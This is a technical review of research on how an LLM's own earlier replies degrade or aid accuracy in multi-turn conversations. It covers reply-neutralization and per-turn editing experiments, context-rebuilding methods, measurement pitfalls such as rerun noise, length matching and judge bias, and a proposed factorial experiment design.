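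The test also covers only flagged cases, some of which might have come out clean on a second run without any edit. The checker looked only for carry-over, so a new answer could pass while being wrong in some other way. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. The result therefore shows where these errors come from, but not how much of the general decline in long conversations they explain. Measuring that requires scores on whole sets of tasks, including those where the original conversation went well.

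### Scores on whole sets of tasks

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports such scores for 48 tasks per model, comparing final answers with and without the model's earlier replies in the context.

| Model | With replies | Without replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

A third model, Llama-4 Scout, scored 10.4 points higher without its earlier replies, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across all three models, 34 tasks succeeded only without the replies and five only with them. Mistral's last reply often still contained a request for more information, although the conversation already included everything it needed. Its earlier replies presumably contained such requests too, so it may have been repeating them.

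In *The Cost of Conversation*, deleting the model's earlier replies raised accuracy for all six video models. The gains ranged from 2.4 points for LLaVA-Video-7B to 12.1 for InternVL3.5-14B, on 3,218 questions per model. They closed only part of the gap to the single-message score, and LLaVA-Video-7B still lost accuracy because its task remained split across messages.

*When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) found the opposite for two of three multimodal models. In its tests, the user's last message relies on a question from an earlier turn. Replacing the old answers with contentless placeholders lowered these two models' accuracy. Restating the earlier question worked much better, raising Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 81.8% to 95.2%. When asked, Qwen3-Omni could recall the question in 96.8% of cases, so it had mostly failed to apply a question it could still retrieve. Old answers are therefore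 not the main problem in every kind of conversation.

### Replaying 2,973 conversations

In their replays, Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with "Acknowledged." They ran five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) on the six kinds of sharded tasks from the original experiments. The user's messages stayed as recorded, so the replays exclude any effect that different replies would have had on what the user wrote next.

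Neutralization raised the average score over 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). The average gives equal weight to each combination of model and task.

The gap between a single complete message and the sharded conversation averaged about 0.186, ranging from 0.137 for Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Neutralization therefore recovered about a seventh of the loss on average. This fraction is approximate because the gap was measured on a slightly different set of 2,989 conversations.

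It would be a mistake to conclude that old replies cause only a seventh of the harm. Neutralization removes useful content along with harmful content, so the 0.027 is a balance of gains and losses. On the four tasks with pass-or-fail scores, the results were:

| Original result | Conversations | Result changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 595 | 303 became successes | 50.9% |
| Success | 1,329 | 195 became failures | 14.7% |

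The edit changed the outcome of 498 conversations, about a quarter of the total, for a net gain of 108. Editing only the failed conversations would have shown a success rate of 51% and none of the 195 losses.

For their length control, Li and colleagues chose 300 conversations before they had any results for the longer placeholder, and 264 were usable. The short placeholder raised the average score by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068.

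The control has two limitations. Li and colleagues matched the number of space-separated words rather than tokens, and token counts differed substantially in a check on Qwen3-14B. A line of code without spaces, for instance, counts as one word but may have many tokens. The confidence interval for the difference between the placeholders also extends almost 0.04 in either direction, which is more than the average effect of 0.027.

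Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, used a similar control on Qwen3-8B. They replaced the earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of equal length and kept the user's messages, the role markers and the order of turns. They then compared the model's next-token predictions with those it made when given the complete task in one message. Replacing the replies brought the two sets of predictions closer together. This comparison doesn't measure whether answers were correct, but it suggests that the content of the replies is one source of the difference.

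Lin and colleagues call the problem self-anchored drift, in which the model's early guesses pull its final answer away from what the user has since written. They also trained the model to make its predictions at the end of a sharded conversation match those it makes when given the complete task. Its accuracy on sharded arithmetic rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its single-message accuracy stayed at 90.2%. The old replies remained in the context, so a model can learn to be less affected by them.

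### Where the average comes from

The average gain in Li and colleagues' replays hides large differences between tasks and models.

| Conversations | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.027 | 0.013 to 0.041 |
| Tool calls ("Actions") | +0.223 | 0.181 to 0.265 |
| Database queries | +0.036 | −0.007 to 0.080 |
| Python functions ("Code") | −0.133 | −0.180 to −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 | −0.186 to −0.111 |

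Tool calls improved in all five models, and the overall gain depends on that task, since the other five tasks average about −0.012. DeepSeek has a similar influence in the other direction, since the other four models average about +0.071. The figure of one seventh therefore describes this mixture of tasks and models and should not be applied to others.

The scoring may explain part of the gain on tool calls. The correct answer is a list of calls, and the grader checks only the last reply. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that a model may reasonably leave out calls it has already listed in earlier replies. It then fails even though the conversation contains the right calls. Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged." prevents this kind of failure, because the model no longer sees any calls it has already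 listed.

In that paper, the model had instructions to list every necessary call each time. Omitting its earlier replies still raised GPT-5-mini's score from 34.8% to 82.6% on 23 tool-call tasks, which suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. But the tasks were chosen from those the model usually failed with the full conversation, and this selection exaggerates the gain.

The same kind of selection may explain why results on code conflict. On 19 programming tasks, also chosen because GPT-5-mini usually failed them, omitting the model's earlier replies raised the score from 15.8% to 73.7%. Li and colleagues included conversations that had succeeded, and found that neutralization lowered code scores in four of five models. An earlier program can contain work that the next version needs, and there are few chances to observe that benefit in a set of mostly failures.

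The placeholder could also hurt performance. Li and colleagues concede that repeating it creates a regular pattern in the context. A model that continued the pattern would acknowledge the last message instead of completing the task. Li and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also replaced replies one at a time, because neutralizing every reply cannot show which ones mattered. They call this procedure Turn Surgery. After each replacement, the model rewrote all the later replies, while the user's messages stayed fixed. They applied it to 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with a single message, and made 1,440 usable edits.

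At least one edit raised the final score in 151 of the conversations (63.7%), and more than one did in 100 of these. The average edit raised the score by 0.148. Some of these conversations would have improved on a rerun without any edit, but in a control on a smaller set of Qwen3-14B conversations, edited versions still scored 0.085 higher than unedited reruns.

Averaged over conversations, 31.5% of the edits to individual replies helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. The share of harmful edits is artificially low because 157 of the conversations were scored pass or fail and had already failed, so no edit could make them worse. All the harm must have occurred in the other 80 conversations, where on average about a third of the edits were harmful. Some of that harm may be tiny, since any drop in score counted as harm.

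The position of a reply did not reliably predict its effect. The correlation between an edit's effect and its distance from the final message was −0.005, so a rule such as "delete the oldest replies first" would not have found the harmful ones. Li and colleagues also repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a finer test, with similar results. For 111 passages of the model's own text in 30 conversations, the test compares repeated final answers from versions with and without the passage. Removing a passage raised accuracy by 2 points on average. For 16 passages, the effect was at least 25 points in either direction, compared with about nine expected by chance. A few passages seem to have a strong influence, while most have little or none.

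### Signs inside the model

If influential replies left a recognizable trace inside the model, a developer could find them without rerunning the conversation. Li and colleagues looked for such a trace in Qwen3-14B, on tool calls, code and table captions. At each user message after an edited reply, they measured how much the edit changed the residual stream, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next.

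Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed the residual stream slightly more than edits with no effect. Pooling all the conversations reversed this result, because the two kinds of edit came from different mixtures of tasks. When Li and colleagues examined each task separately, the size of the change in the residual stream distinguished helpful edits only on code. A shift in attention among the earlier replies distinguished them only on tool calls, and the amount of attention to the edited reply did not distinguish them on any task.

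Li and colleagues also tried to reverse the benefit of an edit by restoring the original values of the residual stream at the last user message. On table captions, two separate sets of conversations gave broadly similar results, but the effects in the second set were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They conclude that no internal signature is common to all the tasks. These measurements come from one model, so they do not rule out a clearer signal in others.

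### When the conversation depends on the replies

Old replies matter most when they contain something that the user's messages do not. In the real conversations Huang and colleagues studied, 33.1% of later user messages referred back to an earlier turn without giving concrete feedback, and 30.5% gave feedback on a reply. For both kinds of follow-up, GPT-5.2's answers when placeholders replaced its earlier replies won only about 30% of comparisons against its answers with the full conversation. For requests that stood alone, the two sets of answers did about equally well.

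The model's earlier replies also show what the user has already tried. In one WildChat conversation, a user followed the model's advice for fixing an error in a Java project and reported that the error persisted. When placeholders replaced the model's earlier replies, the model recommended the same installation steps again. Those steps were in the missing reply, and the user's message mentioned only that the error was still there.

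The most extreme case is τ²-bench, in which a customer-service agent uses tools to solve telephone problems. Three recent models solved between 68.4% and 78.9% of the tasks with the full conversation, but none when the assistant's messages were omitted. Those messages contained the only record of the tool results, so without them the agent repeated its lookups until it ran out of steps. The drop therefore shows the value of the tool results rather than of the model's own prose. A fairer test of the prose would keep the tool results and remove only the text around them.

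### Rebuilding the request from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a more careful alternative to omission, called AC3. Before the model answers, an analyzer, which is a second model or another copy of the same one, works in three steps:

1. It reads only the user's messages (and any standing instructions) and writes a complete description of the task.
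2. It reads the whole conversation and lists which parts of the earlier replies fit that description and which do not.
3. It edits the context. One option adds the analysis to the conversation, and another, called Reset, replaces the conversation with the task description and the earlier work that passed the check.

The researchers tested Reset on all 107 database tasks, without selecting the difficult ones. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers.

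| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 56.1% |
| Faithful summary, one extra model call per turn | 53.3% |
| User's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| Conversation with replies omitted | 69.2% |
| Reset | 75.7% |
| Original task in a single message | 94.4% |

Omitting the replies recovered about a third of the gap between the full conversation and the single message (13.1 of 38.3 points), and Reset recovered about half. Joining the user's messages removes both the replies and the turn boundaries, but most of the gap remained. On these tasks, much of the loss may therefore come from how the separate messages word the request. Rewording reduced performance very little in the first sharding experiments, but those experiments had excluded instructions on which it did reduce performance. Reset also writes a clearer version of the request, so its advantage over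 omission may not come from choosing better which replies to keep.

The faithful summary did not help, whereas Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries worked well in real conversations. In a sharded task, a faithful summary keeps any wrong early answers. When the researchers removed an instruction to look for errors, none of the 340 summaries mentioned one. In real conversations, users often move on to a new request, and a short note about the previous one may be enough.

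The most surprising result came from comparing the final accuracy of the normal analyzer with that of a version that could read the model's replies while it wrote the task description. The researchers added the analysis to the conversation in both cases.

| Condition | Arithmetic | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzer reads only the user's messages first | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Analyzer reads the replies as well | 40% | 11% | 8% |
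| No analyzer | 60% | 16% | 4% |

On arithmetic and code, using an analyzer that had read the replies gave worse results than using no analyzer. Telling it to separate what the user had stated from what the assistant had assumed did not close the gap. These are single runs on 19 to 25 difficult tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, though the drop is large on all three. The same problem could affect any model used to review or grade a conversation. Huang and colleagues had a similar worry about their GPT-5 judge and repeated their comparison with a judge that read only the user's messages. Placeholders then often did about as well as the full conversation.

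Another possible explanation for AC3's gains on arithmetic is that the analyses already contained the answer. In a larger test with three other models, 47% of the analyses of arithmetic problems did, and Reset brought no gain on the rest. On code and database tasks, at most 1% of the analyses contained the answer, and the gains remained.

### Keeping the useful replies

Reset is less selective than its design suggests. In the test that removed passages one at a time, it kept only five of the 66 passages the researchers could trace, and none of the useful ones. On τ²-bench it avoided the collapse to zero, but a version that limits the number of resets still scored 7 to 12 points below keeping the full conversation.

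A selective method has to predict which replies will help. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to give GPT-5.2 its earlier replies. This preserved over 99% of the performance of always including them while using 87% of the tokens. But the classifier was weak at predicting which context would give the better answer. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.61 out of 1.

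Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, work with the model's separate interpretations of what the user wants rather than with its whole replies. Suppose a user looking for a flight writes "Not before 6 p.m.", and the model records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Every flight it then proposes will be wrong, but a rejection alone does not show which interpretation is wrong.

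Their method, Loci, estimates the probability of each flight the user might want, given the recorded interpretations and the rejection. Each interpretation's suspicion score is the total probability of the flights it rules out. If flights after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 0.9, the mistaken time limit has a score of 0.9. Loci removes an interpretation with a high score, prompts the user to confirm one with a middling score, and keeps the rest.

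In free-form conversations on four subjects, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns to reach the right answer than the best competing method. Loci requires a finite list of things the user might want, and the tests assume the user's confirmations are reliable. Booking a flight can meet these conditions, but an open request such as "improve this essay" has no such list.

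## Measurement errors that recur across these designs

### Reruns that succeed by chance

Suppose a model fails a conversation. A researcher edits one of its earlier replies, has the model write the rest again and gets a correct answer. The edit may have helped, or the model may just have succeeded on a second try. If any rerun succeeds with probability *q* whatever the edit, and reruns are independent, the chance of at least one success among six is

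1 − (1 − *q*)⁶

This comes to 47% for *q* = 0.1 and 74% for *q* = 0.2.

For Turn Surgery, Li and colleagues made about six edited versions of each conversation. In 76 of the 157 failures on pass-or-fail tasks (48.4%), at least one edited version succeeded. Even if no edit helped, reruns that each had a slightly more than 10% chance of success would produce the same figure.

The formula somewhat overstates the danger, because conversations differ in how often a rerun succeeds. If half of them never succeeded on a rerun and the other half did so 20% of the time, the average would still be 10%, but only 37% of the conversations would succeed at least once in six tries. Even so, the 48.4% alone is not enough to conclude that the edits worked.

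To answer this objection, Li and colleagues ran an unedited replay for each edit, keeping the original reply and having the model regenerate all the later ones. On 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, the edited versions scored 0.0847 higher than the unedited replays (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of the 219 edits, 57 scored higher than their unedited replay, 127 tied with it and 35 scored lower. Luck therefore does not explain the whole gain for this model, but the other four models had no such control.

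Comparing results with an unedited replay accounts for luck, but not for the effect of choosing conversations that went badly. When Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations, the score was 0.358 higher than when they reran the last answer without edits. The gain was only 0.027 across the full set of replays, which included successful conversations.

### Noise at temperature zero

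This control is still needed at a temperature of zero. Li and colleagues used that setting throughout, yet the edits they repeated did not always have the same effect. They had chosen the edits with the largest effects on the first run, and some of those effects were probably due to chance, so the effects of typical edits may be more repeatable.

The amount of noise depends on the setup. Serval ran Qwen3-8B locally and reloaded the model before each run. Each of five ledger task runs gave the same number of errors on all three repeats. Without reloading, the repeats differed by at most one error. Users of a commercial service cannot control the hardware in this way, so they have to measure the noise.

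In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study memory systems, which store a user's past conversations and select a few records for the model to read. They build the memory twice from the same records, changing only the order in which the system processes them, and compare the model's answers. In one test, the two orders led to identical prompts for 549 questions, but the answers still differed in about 12.5% of cases. A researcher who collected only one answer per condition would have mistaken these differences for an effect of order.

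Their remedy is to collect several answers to each prompt and subtract one rate of disagreement from another:

excess disagreement = disagreement between conditions − disagreement within a condition

In the main comparison, answers disagreed 63.0% of the time across different orders and 10.1% across repeats of the same prompt, a difference of 52.9 percentage points.

### Late turns that are harder turns

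In Serval's ledger task, long-distance repeats occur only in the late steps, so those steps contain a type of question that the early steps lack. The table shows the errors on one of the two machines.

| What the model had to recognize | Errors before step 200 | Errors after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Repeats from 150 steps earlier | No such repeats | 20 of 80 |
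| Repeats from 300 steps earlier | No such repeats | 8 of 80 |
| New codes | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |

The share of repeats the model missed rises from 5.8% to 12.3% when all repeats are counted together, but falls from 5.8% to 4.0% for the repeats that occur in both halves. False alarms on new codes did increase, but these items also become harder, because the model has to tell a late code apart from many more earlier ones. Serval acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of time, context length and the number of codes to remember.

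Question difficulty can also hide a decline. In *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks*, Utsha, Mostafa and colleagues (2026) give a model a written description of a network, such as a map of interacting proteins, and ask about it over eight turns. Accuracy on the main questions rose from 84.8% in turns 1–4 to 92.3% in turns 5–8 for Qwen3-8B, and from 58.9% to 65.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude that accuracy dipped at particular turns because the questions were harder, not because they came later. The later questions may also have been easier overall, so the rise does not show that a long conversation helped.

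In Utsha and colleagues' eight-turn conversations, the last turn challenges an earlier answer, and Qwen3-8B handled only 65.6% of these challenges correctly. They score the challenges separately from the other questions. A single curve through all eight turns would have shown a sharp drop at the end caused by the type of question.

Asking the same questions at different positions keeps differences in their difficulty from looking like degradation. Suppose a model answers four unrelated questions correctly 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, wherever they appear. If the experimenter always asks them in that order, accuracy seems to fall by 30 points. If the experimenter rotates the order so that each question appears equally often in each position, average accuracy is 75% at every position. Any change in accuracy across positions that remains after rotation must come from the position or from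 the text before the question.

A question that depends on an earlier message cannot be rotated, but the experimenter can compare it with a complete version asked alone. Utsha and colleagues did this in a shorter study, where the network appeared only in the first message. With their written description, accuracy was 75.5% when the question was asked alone and 73.5% when it came in the second turn. With a table of raw measurements, which was usually much longer, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. Because the questions were the same, their difficulty cannot explain why accuracy fell so much more with the table.

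### Length matched in the wrong unit

Li and colleagues matched their long placeholder to the original replies by counting words separated by spaces, but models process tokens. Suppose that "Acknowledged." takes three tokens, an ordinary English word 1.3 and a space-separated piece of code four. A 100-word explanation then has 130 tokens and its replacement 300, while 100 words of code have 400 tokens and their replacement 300. If extra tokens do harm, the word-matched control would understate the benefit of removing prose replies and overstate the benefit of removing code.

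Prompts that differ in length can also differ in format. Serval's list of the codes already seen made a shorter prompt than the irrelevant block (a median of 6,250 tokens against 6,668 at step 100) but damaged the counter more. A draft of the paper cited this as evidence that the content caused the damage.

Serval then built an irrelevant block with the same heading, layout and number of codes as the list, so that the prompts differed in length by a median of 0.14%. Both blocks broke the counter in 19 of 20 runs, and Serval withdrew the claim.

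That result does not prove that the two blocks are equally harmful. The ratio of their error rates was 0.91, but its 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 2.5, and Serval had decided in advance to call them equivalent only if the interval lay between 0.8 and 1.25. Another of Serval's tests counted as passed if it found no statistically significant increase. Serval later criticized this rule because a study with fewer errors passes more easily, even if it is too small to detect an increase.

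Xu and colleagues match token counts exactly. They count tokens across the whole prompt with a fixed tokenizer, then add neutral padding to the section that holds the memory records, leaving the evidence, question and answer options unchanged.

Evidence can start at different positions in two prompts even when they have the same total number of tokens. For one memory system, Xu and colleagues therefore add text both before and after the records, so that the evidence and the question start at the same positions in both prompts. The table illustrates this padding with invented token counts.

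| Part of the prompt, in order | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 40 | 40 |
| Padding | 40 | 0 |
| Other records | 60 | 100 |
| Evidence | 50 | 50 |
| Other records | 90 | 20 |
| Padding | 0 | 70 |
| Total before the question | 280 | 280 |

In both versions, 140 tokens precede the evidence and 280 precede the question. Using masking to hold positions constant leaves a gap in the position numbers, which can itself do harm.

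The choice of padding can affect the result, so Xu and colleagues use two kinds, made of the word "one" and the letter "x" respectively. With positions aligned, reversing the order of the records raised accuracy by 7.1 points with one kind of padding and lowered it by 1.7 points with the other. Both changes were well within the margin of error, but a study with only one kind of padding might have reported a gain or a loss. An exact match in token count also holds for only one tokenizer. Xu and colleagues gave the same prompts to Qwen3-8B, which splits text differently, so the prompts may not have been equal in length for that model.

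Tests that restore a deleted passage need a control too, because adding any record might help. In one test, Xu and colleagues measured 21% accuracy when the memory lacked the record that supported the answer and 88% when they put it back. When they added an unhelpful record instead and kept the prompt the same length, accuracy was 28%. The content of the restored record therefore accounts for most of the gain.

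If prompts that exceed a length limit are never sent but are scored as wrong answers, the results greatly exaggerate how badly a model reasons over long text. On a yeast protein network, Utsha and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.6% with their description and 36.1% with the table of measurements, but they counted as wrong the 56.6% of table prompts that exceeded their length limit. On questions where both versions fitted within the limit and produced an answer, the scores were 79.5% and 73.7%. Dropping the unsent prompts, however, leaves mostly the smaller networks. Reporting both sets of scores shows how much of the gap comes from the limit.

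### Simulated users and fixed scripts

In the sharding experiments of Laban and colleagues, the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, which makes the conversation more natural but confounds ablations. If an experimenter changes the model's first reply and lets the simulated user continue, the next user message may present the facts in a different order or in different words. This can bias the measured effect of that reply in either direction, since the simulated user might compensate for a bad reply or be misled by it.

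Replay keeps the user's messages fixed, but some may no longer make sense once the model's replies are edited. In the earlier ticket example, the model asks how many tickets the user needs, and the user answers "Five." If "Acknowledged." replaces the question, the model has to guess what the number refers to. This puts the edited version at a disadvantage, so replay can understate the harm that old replies do.

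Replay can also overstate that harm, because a real user might prevent some of it by adapting, for instance by objecting to a bad reply.

To avoid dangling answers, an experimenter can write all the user's messages in advance so that each makes sense after any reply. To measure adaptation, the experimenter can test the same edit both with fixed messages and with a simulated user who reacts to it. The difference between the two effects estimates how much of the edit's effect comes from the user's reactions. This estimate requires many runs because conversations with a reactive user vary more.

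### Judges and scoring programs

A model judge that reads the whole conversation may also be distracted by the old replies and prefer an answer that continues them, which would favor the full-history condition. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that placeholders did relatively better when their judge saw only the user's messages.

A judge without access to the replies cannot identify what "the second one" refers to, so it may accept an answer that names the wrong item. A finding that holds under judges with and without the replies is therefore stronger than one that holds under only one of them.

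A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be biased toward one condition. The GPT-5 judge in this study agreed with human annotators at least 90% of the time. If a judge errs in 10% of comparisons and every error favors the same condition, a 50–50 result becomes 60–40. Researchers should therefore check both how many errors a judge makes and whether they favor one condition.

Scoring programs can also bias results. Serval's original program gave each reply only one label, so when both the count and the sum were wrong, it recorded only the counter error. The irrelevant block made the count wrong in 5,072 of 8,000 replies on one machine, which means the program could have missed many wrong sums. That could have produced the finding that the block damaged the counter and left the arithmetic nearly intact. After an outside review, Serval scored each part separately, and the finding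 held.

A scoring program can also mark a correct answer wrong. When Utsha and colleagues asked their questions in ordinary prose, measured accuracy was 42.6% if the program matched the visible text and 65.6% if it first converted each answer to a standard form. If replies become wordier late in a conversation, strict matching will make later turns look worse than they are. Checking a sample of rejected answers by hand at each position in the conversation would reveal this.

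### Selection in real conversations

Real users decide when to stop, so the conversations that reach a late turn are not a random sample. Huang and colleagues found cases in WildChat where a user abandoned a conversation and started a new one.

The average success rate can change during a conversation because some users leave, even if the model's ability stays constant. Suppose 50 users have easy tasks, on which the model succeeds 90% of the time, and 50 have hard ones, on which it succeeds 50% of the time. Neither rate changes during the conversation, and the average starts at 70%. If 30 users with hard tasks give up, the average for those who remain rises to 79%. If 30 users with easy tasks leave satisfied instead, it falls to 61%.

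Requests also change with conversation length. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) analyzed 670 conversations from a commercial collection. The last user message contained a median of 54.5% of the distinct content words the user had written in conversations with two user messages, and 18.2% in conversations with five or more.

This is mostly because one short message makes up a smaller share of a longer conversation. Overall, the last message contained a median of 35.6% of the user's words, and a random sample of the same length would have contained 34.4%. But the missing words can include requirements. The last message left out at least one kind of earlier requirement or request in 36.5% of conversations with two user messages and 72.2% of those with five or more. A model at a late turn therefore more often depends on information scattered across messages, which could lower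 its score even if length itself did no harm.

Tannenbaum also followed the same 187 conversations through their first five user messages so that dropouts would not change the averages. People who write five messages may still differ from other users, and this method cannot show whether a later message was part of the user's original plan or a response to what the model wrote. To test causation, Tannenbaum proposes running the same final message with the full history, with only the user's earlier messages, and with no history.

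### Averages that hide reliability

Many of the ablations that followed the sharding experiments, including most of Li and colleagues' replays and the padding experiments by Du and colleagues, ran each condition only once. They therefore cannot show which cause makes a model less reliable.

Suppose a model passes about 50 of 100 tasks. It may always solve the same 50 tasks and never the others, or it may solve each task half the time. One run per task cannot distinguish these cases, although unreliability is 0 for every task in the first case and close to 100 in the second.

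The same uncertainty affects the pass-or-fail results that changed when Li and colleagues neutralized the earlier replies. If rerunning the conversations had caused all the changes, new successes and new failures would be about equally common, so the surplus of new successes is good evidence of a real average effect. The remaining changes could be noise, real gains and losses that cancel out, or a mixture of the two. Rerunning the same conversations unedited would show how many changes to expect without an edit.

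Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs when the task is given in a single message, but much less of it in sharded conversations. A single run therefore gives a nearly fixed score for the single-message version and one draw from a wide range of scores for the conversation. The average over many tasks can still be accurate, but the result for any one task is unreliable.

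Two runs per task are enough for a rough measure of reliability on pass-or-fail tasks. If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance that two independent runs disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 50% when it succeeds half the time. The disagreement rate, averaged over many tasks, shows whether a cause makes outcomes less predictable. Estimating the best and worst tenth of runs on each task takes many more repetitions.

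### Points lost and share lost

A model that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose. Laban and colleagues note that this partly explains why small models did not seem to degrade more than large ones. The table compares some of their results, with losses calculated from the scores.

| Model and task | Single message | Sharded | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tool calls | 95.4 | 33.3 | 62.1 | 65% |
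| OLMo-2-13B, tool calls | 56.1 | 13.8 | 42.3 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1, Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 24.0 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python functions | 27.4 | 21.7 | 5.7 | 21% |

On tool calls, Claude lost more points but OLMo lost a larger share of its score. On Python functions, GPT-4.1 lost four times as many points as Llama, but they lost similar shares of their scores. Shares can also mislead, because a change of one or two points can look enormous when a score is near zero. Reporting both scores lets readers calculate either measure.

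On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% for MMLU's four-option questions. In Du and colleagues' experiment, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% with essays as filler, a loss of 38% of its score. Its margin over chance fell from 38.2 points to 14.0, a loss of 63%.

Whether two causes seem to reinforce each other can depend on the scale used. The table shows the harm from rejected proposals in Intent-Eval on three scales.

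| Measure of the harm | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Share of the score lost | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| Factor by which the odds of a correct answer fell | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The rejected proposal lowered the score by about the same number of points in both formats. The drop was a larger share of the score in the conversation, but a larger change in odds in the single message. Researchers who want to test whether one cause makes another worse should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

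## A crossed experiment that varies all four causes

To find out how the causes interact, an experimenter has to test every combination of their levels on the same scored tasks. Statisticians call this a crossed, or factorial, design.

### The whole task in the last message

The scored question comes last, and its message contains every fact the model needs. For example, one of Chen and colleagues' database tasks is to find the cities that more than one employee under 30 comes from. The last message would contain the full request and the structure of the database. The model could answer it in a new conversation, so any drop in its score must come from the earlier history and not from late disclosure.

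This choice also makes tasks easier to find. Any set of complete questions with checkable answers will do, because nobody has to cut instructions into shards. The questions should not be too easy, since using Shakespeare's plays as filler hurt performance mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty.

The design cannot show how well a model finds a fact from an early turn. It also probably understates the harm that old replies do in a conversation about one task. The earlier replies here answer other questions, so they contain no wrong first attempt at the scored task that could mislead the model. A separate condition could measure that harm by revealing the same task over several turns.

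### Forty exchanges in four turns or forty

Suppose the history is fixed at 8,000 tokens. The experimenter can divide it into 4 turns of 2,000 tokens or 40 turns of 200. Writing each version from scratch would change the content along with the number of turns.

A cleaner method starts with 40 questions of 40 tokens each and their answers of 160 tokens each. In the 40-turn version, each question is a separate message. In the 4-turn version, each user message contains ten questions and each reply contains the ten answers. Both versions contain the same words. To raise the token count, the experimenter adds more question-answer pairs.

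| History | Question–answer pairs | Pairs per turn in 4 turns | Pairs per turn in 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| 32,000 tokens | 160 | 40 | 4 |

A history of 2,000 tokens would have only ten pairs, too few to fill 40 turns.

Grouping the questions moves each answer farther from its question. When the total token count is fixed, grouping also necessarily makes each turn longer. The experiment could instead fix turn length and let the total vary.

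*MT-PingEval* made both comparisons by running two Gemini models with every combination of its token and turn limits. When the token limit per turn was fixed, adding turns let the models exchange more tokens in total, but scores in three of the games did not consistently improve.

### Who wrote the history, and about what

To vary topical distance, the experimenter writes near and far versions of the pairs and keeps the kind of request the same. Before the question about employees, the near version could contain requests for queries about a hospital's staff, and the far version requests for queries about football results. Neither version may contain a value that the model could mistake for part of the scored task.

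The direction of the effect is uncertain. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) found that earlier questions from another domain lowered accuracy more than earlier questions from the same domain. Gupta and colleagues found only a weak link between distance and harm.

The assistant's text comes in three versions:

- the model's own answers to the earlier questions
- another model's answers to the same questions
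- neutral text of the same length, which is visible to the model but answers nothing.

The chat format marks all three as the assistant's words, so nothing in the input indicates that someone else wrote them. The experimenter should also remove hidden reasoning from both models' answers, as *The Handoff Tax* (2026) did when one model took over a sharded conversation from another.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested the effect of authorship. One of nine models wrote every reply except the last, and either the same model or one of the other eight wrote the last one. They ran all 81 combinations on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, CoQA and Multi-IF. In CoQA the user asks questions about a passage, and in Multi-IF the user adds rules for the answer over three turns.

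Switching models changed the score significantly in 16 of 72 combinations on CoQA and 18 of 72 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four significant changes on each. GPT-5-nano's success rate on Multi-IF rose by 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 7.6 points when GPT-5-nano had written them. The earlier replies themselves may account for some of these changes, because the Multi-IF score depends partly on how well the first model followed the early rules.

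Two models also make different numbers of mistakes, so an apparent effect of which model wrote the history can come from the errors in it. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), a study of agents that work over several sessions, compared histories in which the earlier work was equally successful. Even then, a weaker model generally did better with a stronger model's history than with its own, and a stronger model did worse with a weaker model's history. In the crossed experiment, the simplest safeguard is to use only questions that both models answered correctly.

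Their answers will still differ in style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) studies how a model picks up another model's style from the history. Most of the effect faded within one or two turns after the switch, but some remained up to turn 12. For most of the locally run models, little of the effect carried over to an unrelated task. In one condition, the new model restated the old replies in its own words. The crossed experiment could include this condition for a subset of items to separate a reply's style from its content.

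With two token counts, two turn counts, two distances and three kinds of assistant text, the full crossing has 24 combinations.

### Combinations with no clean version

Some combinations are impossible, and others change an additional factor.

| Combination | Problem | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No history, with a chosen author or subject | An empty history has neither | One baseline outside the crossing |
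| The same words and token count in 4 and 40 turns | Each message adds role tokens | Match the total, then match the words on a subset |
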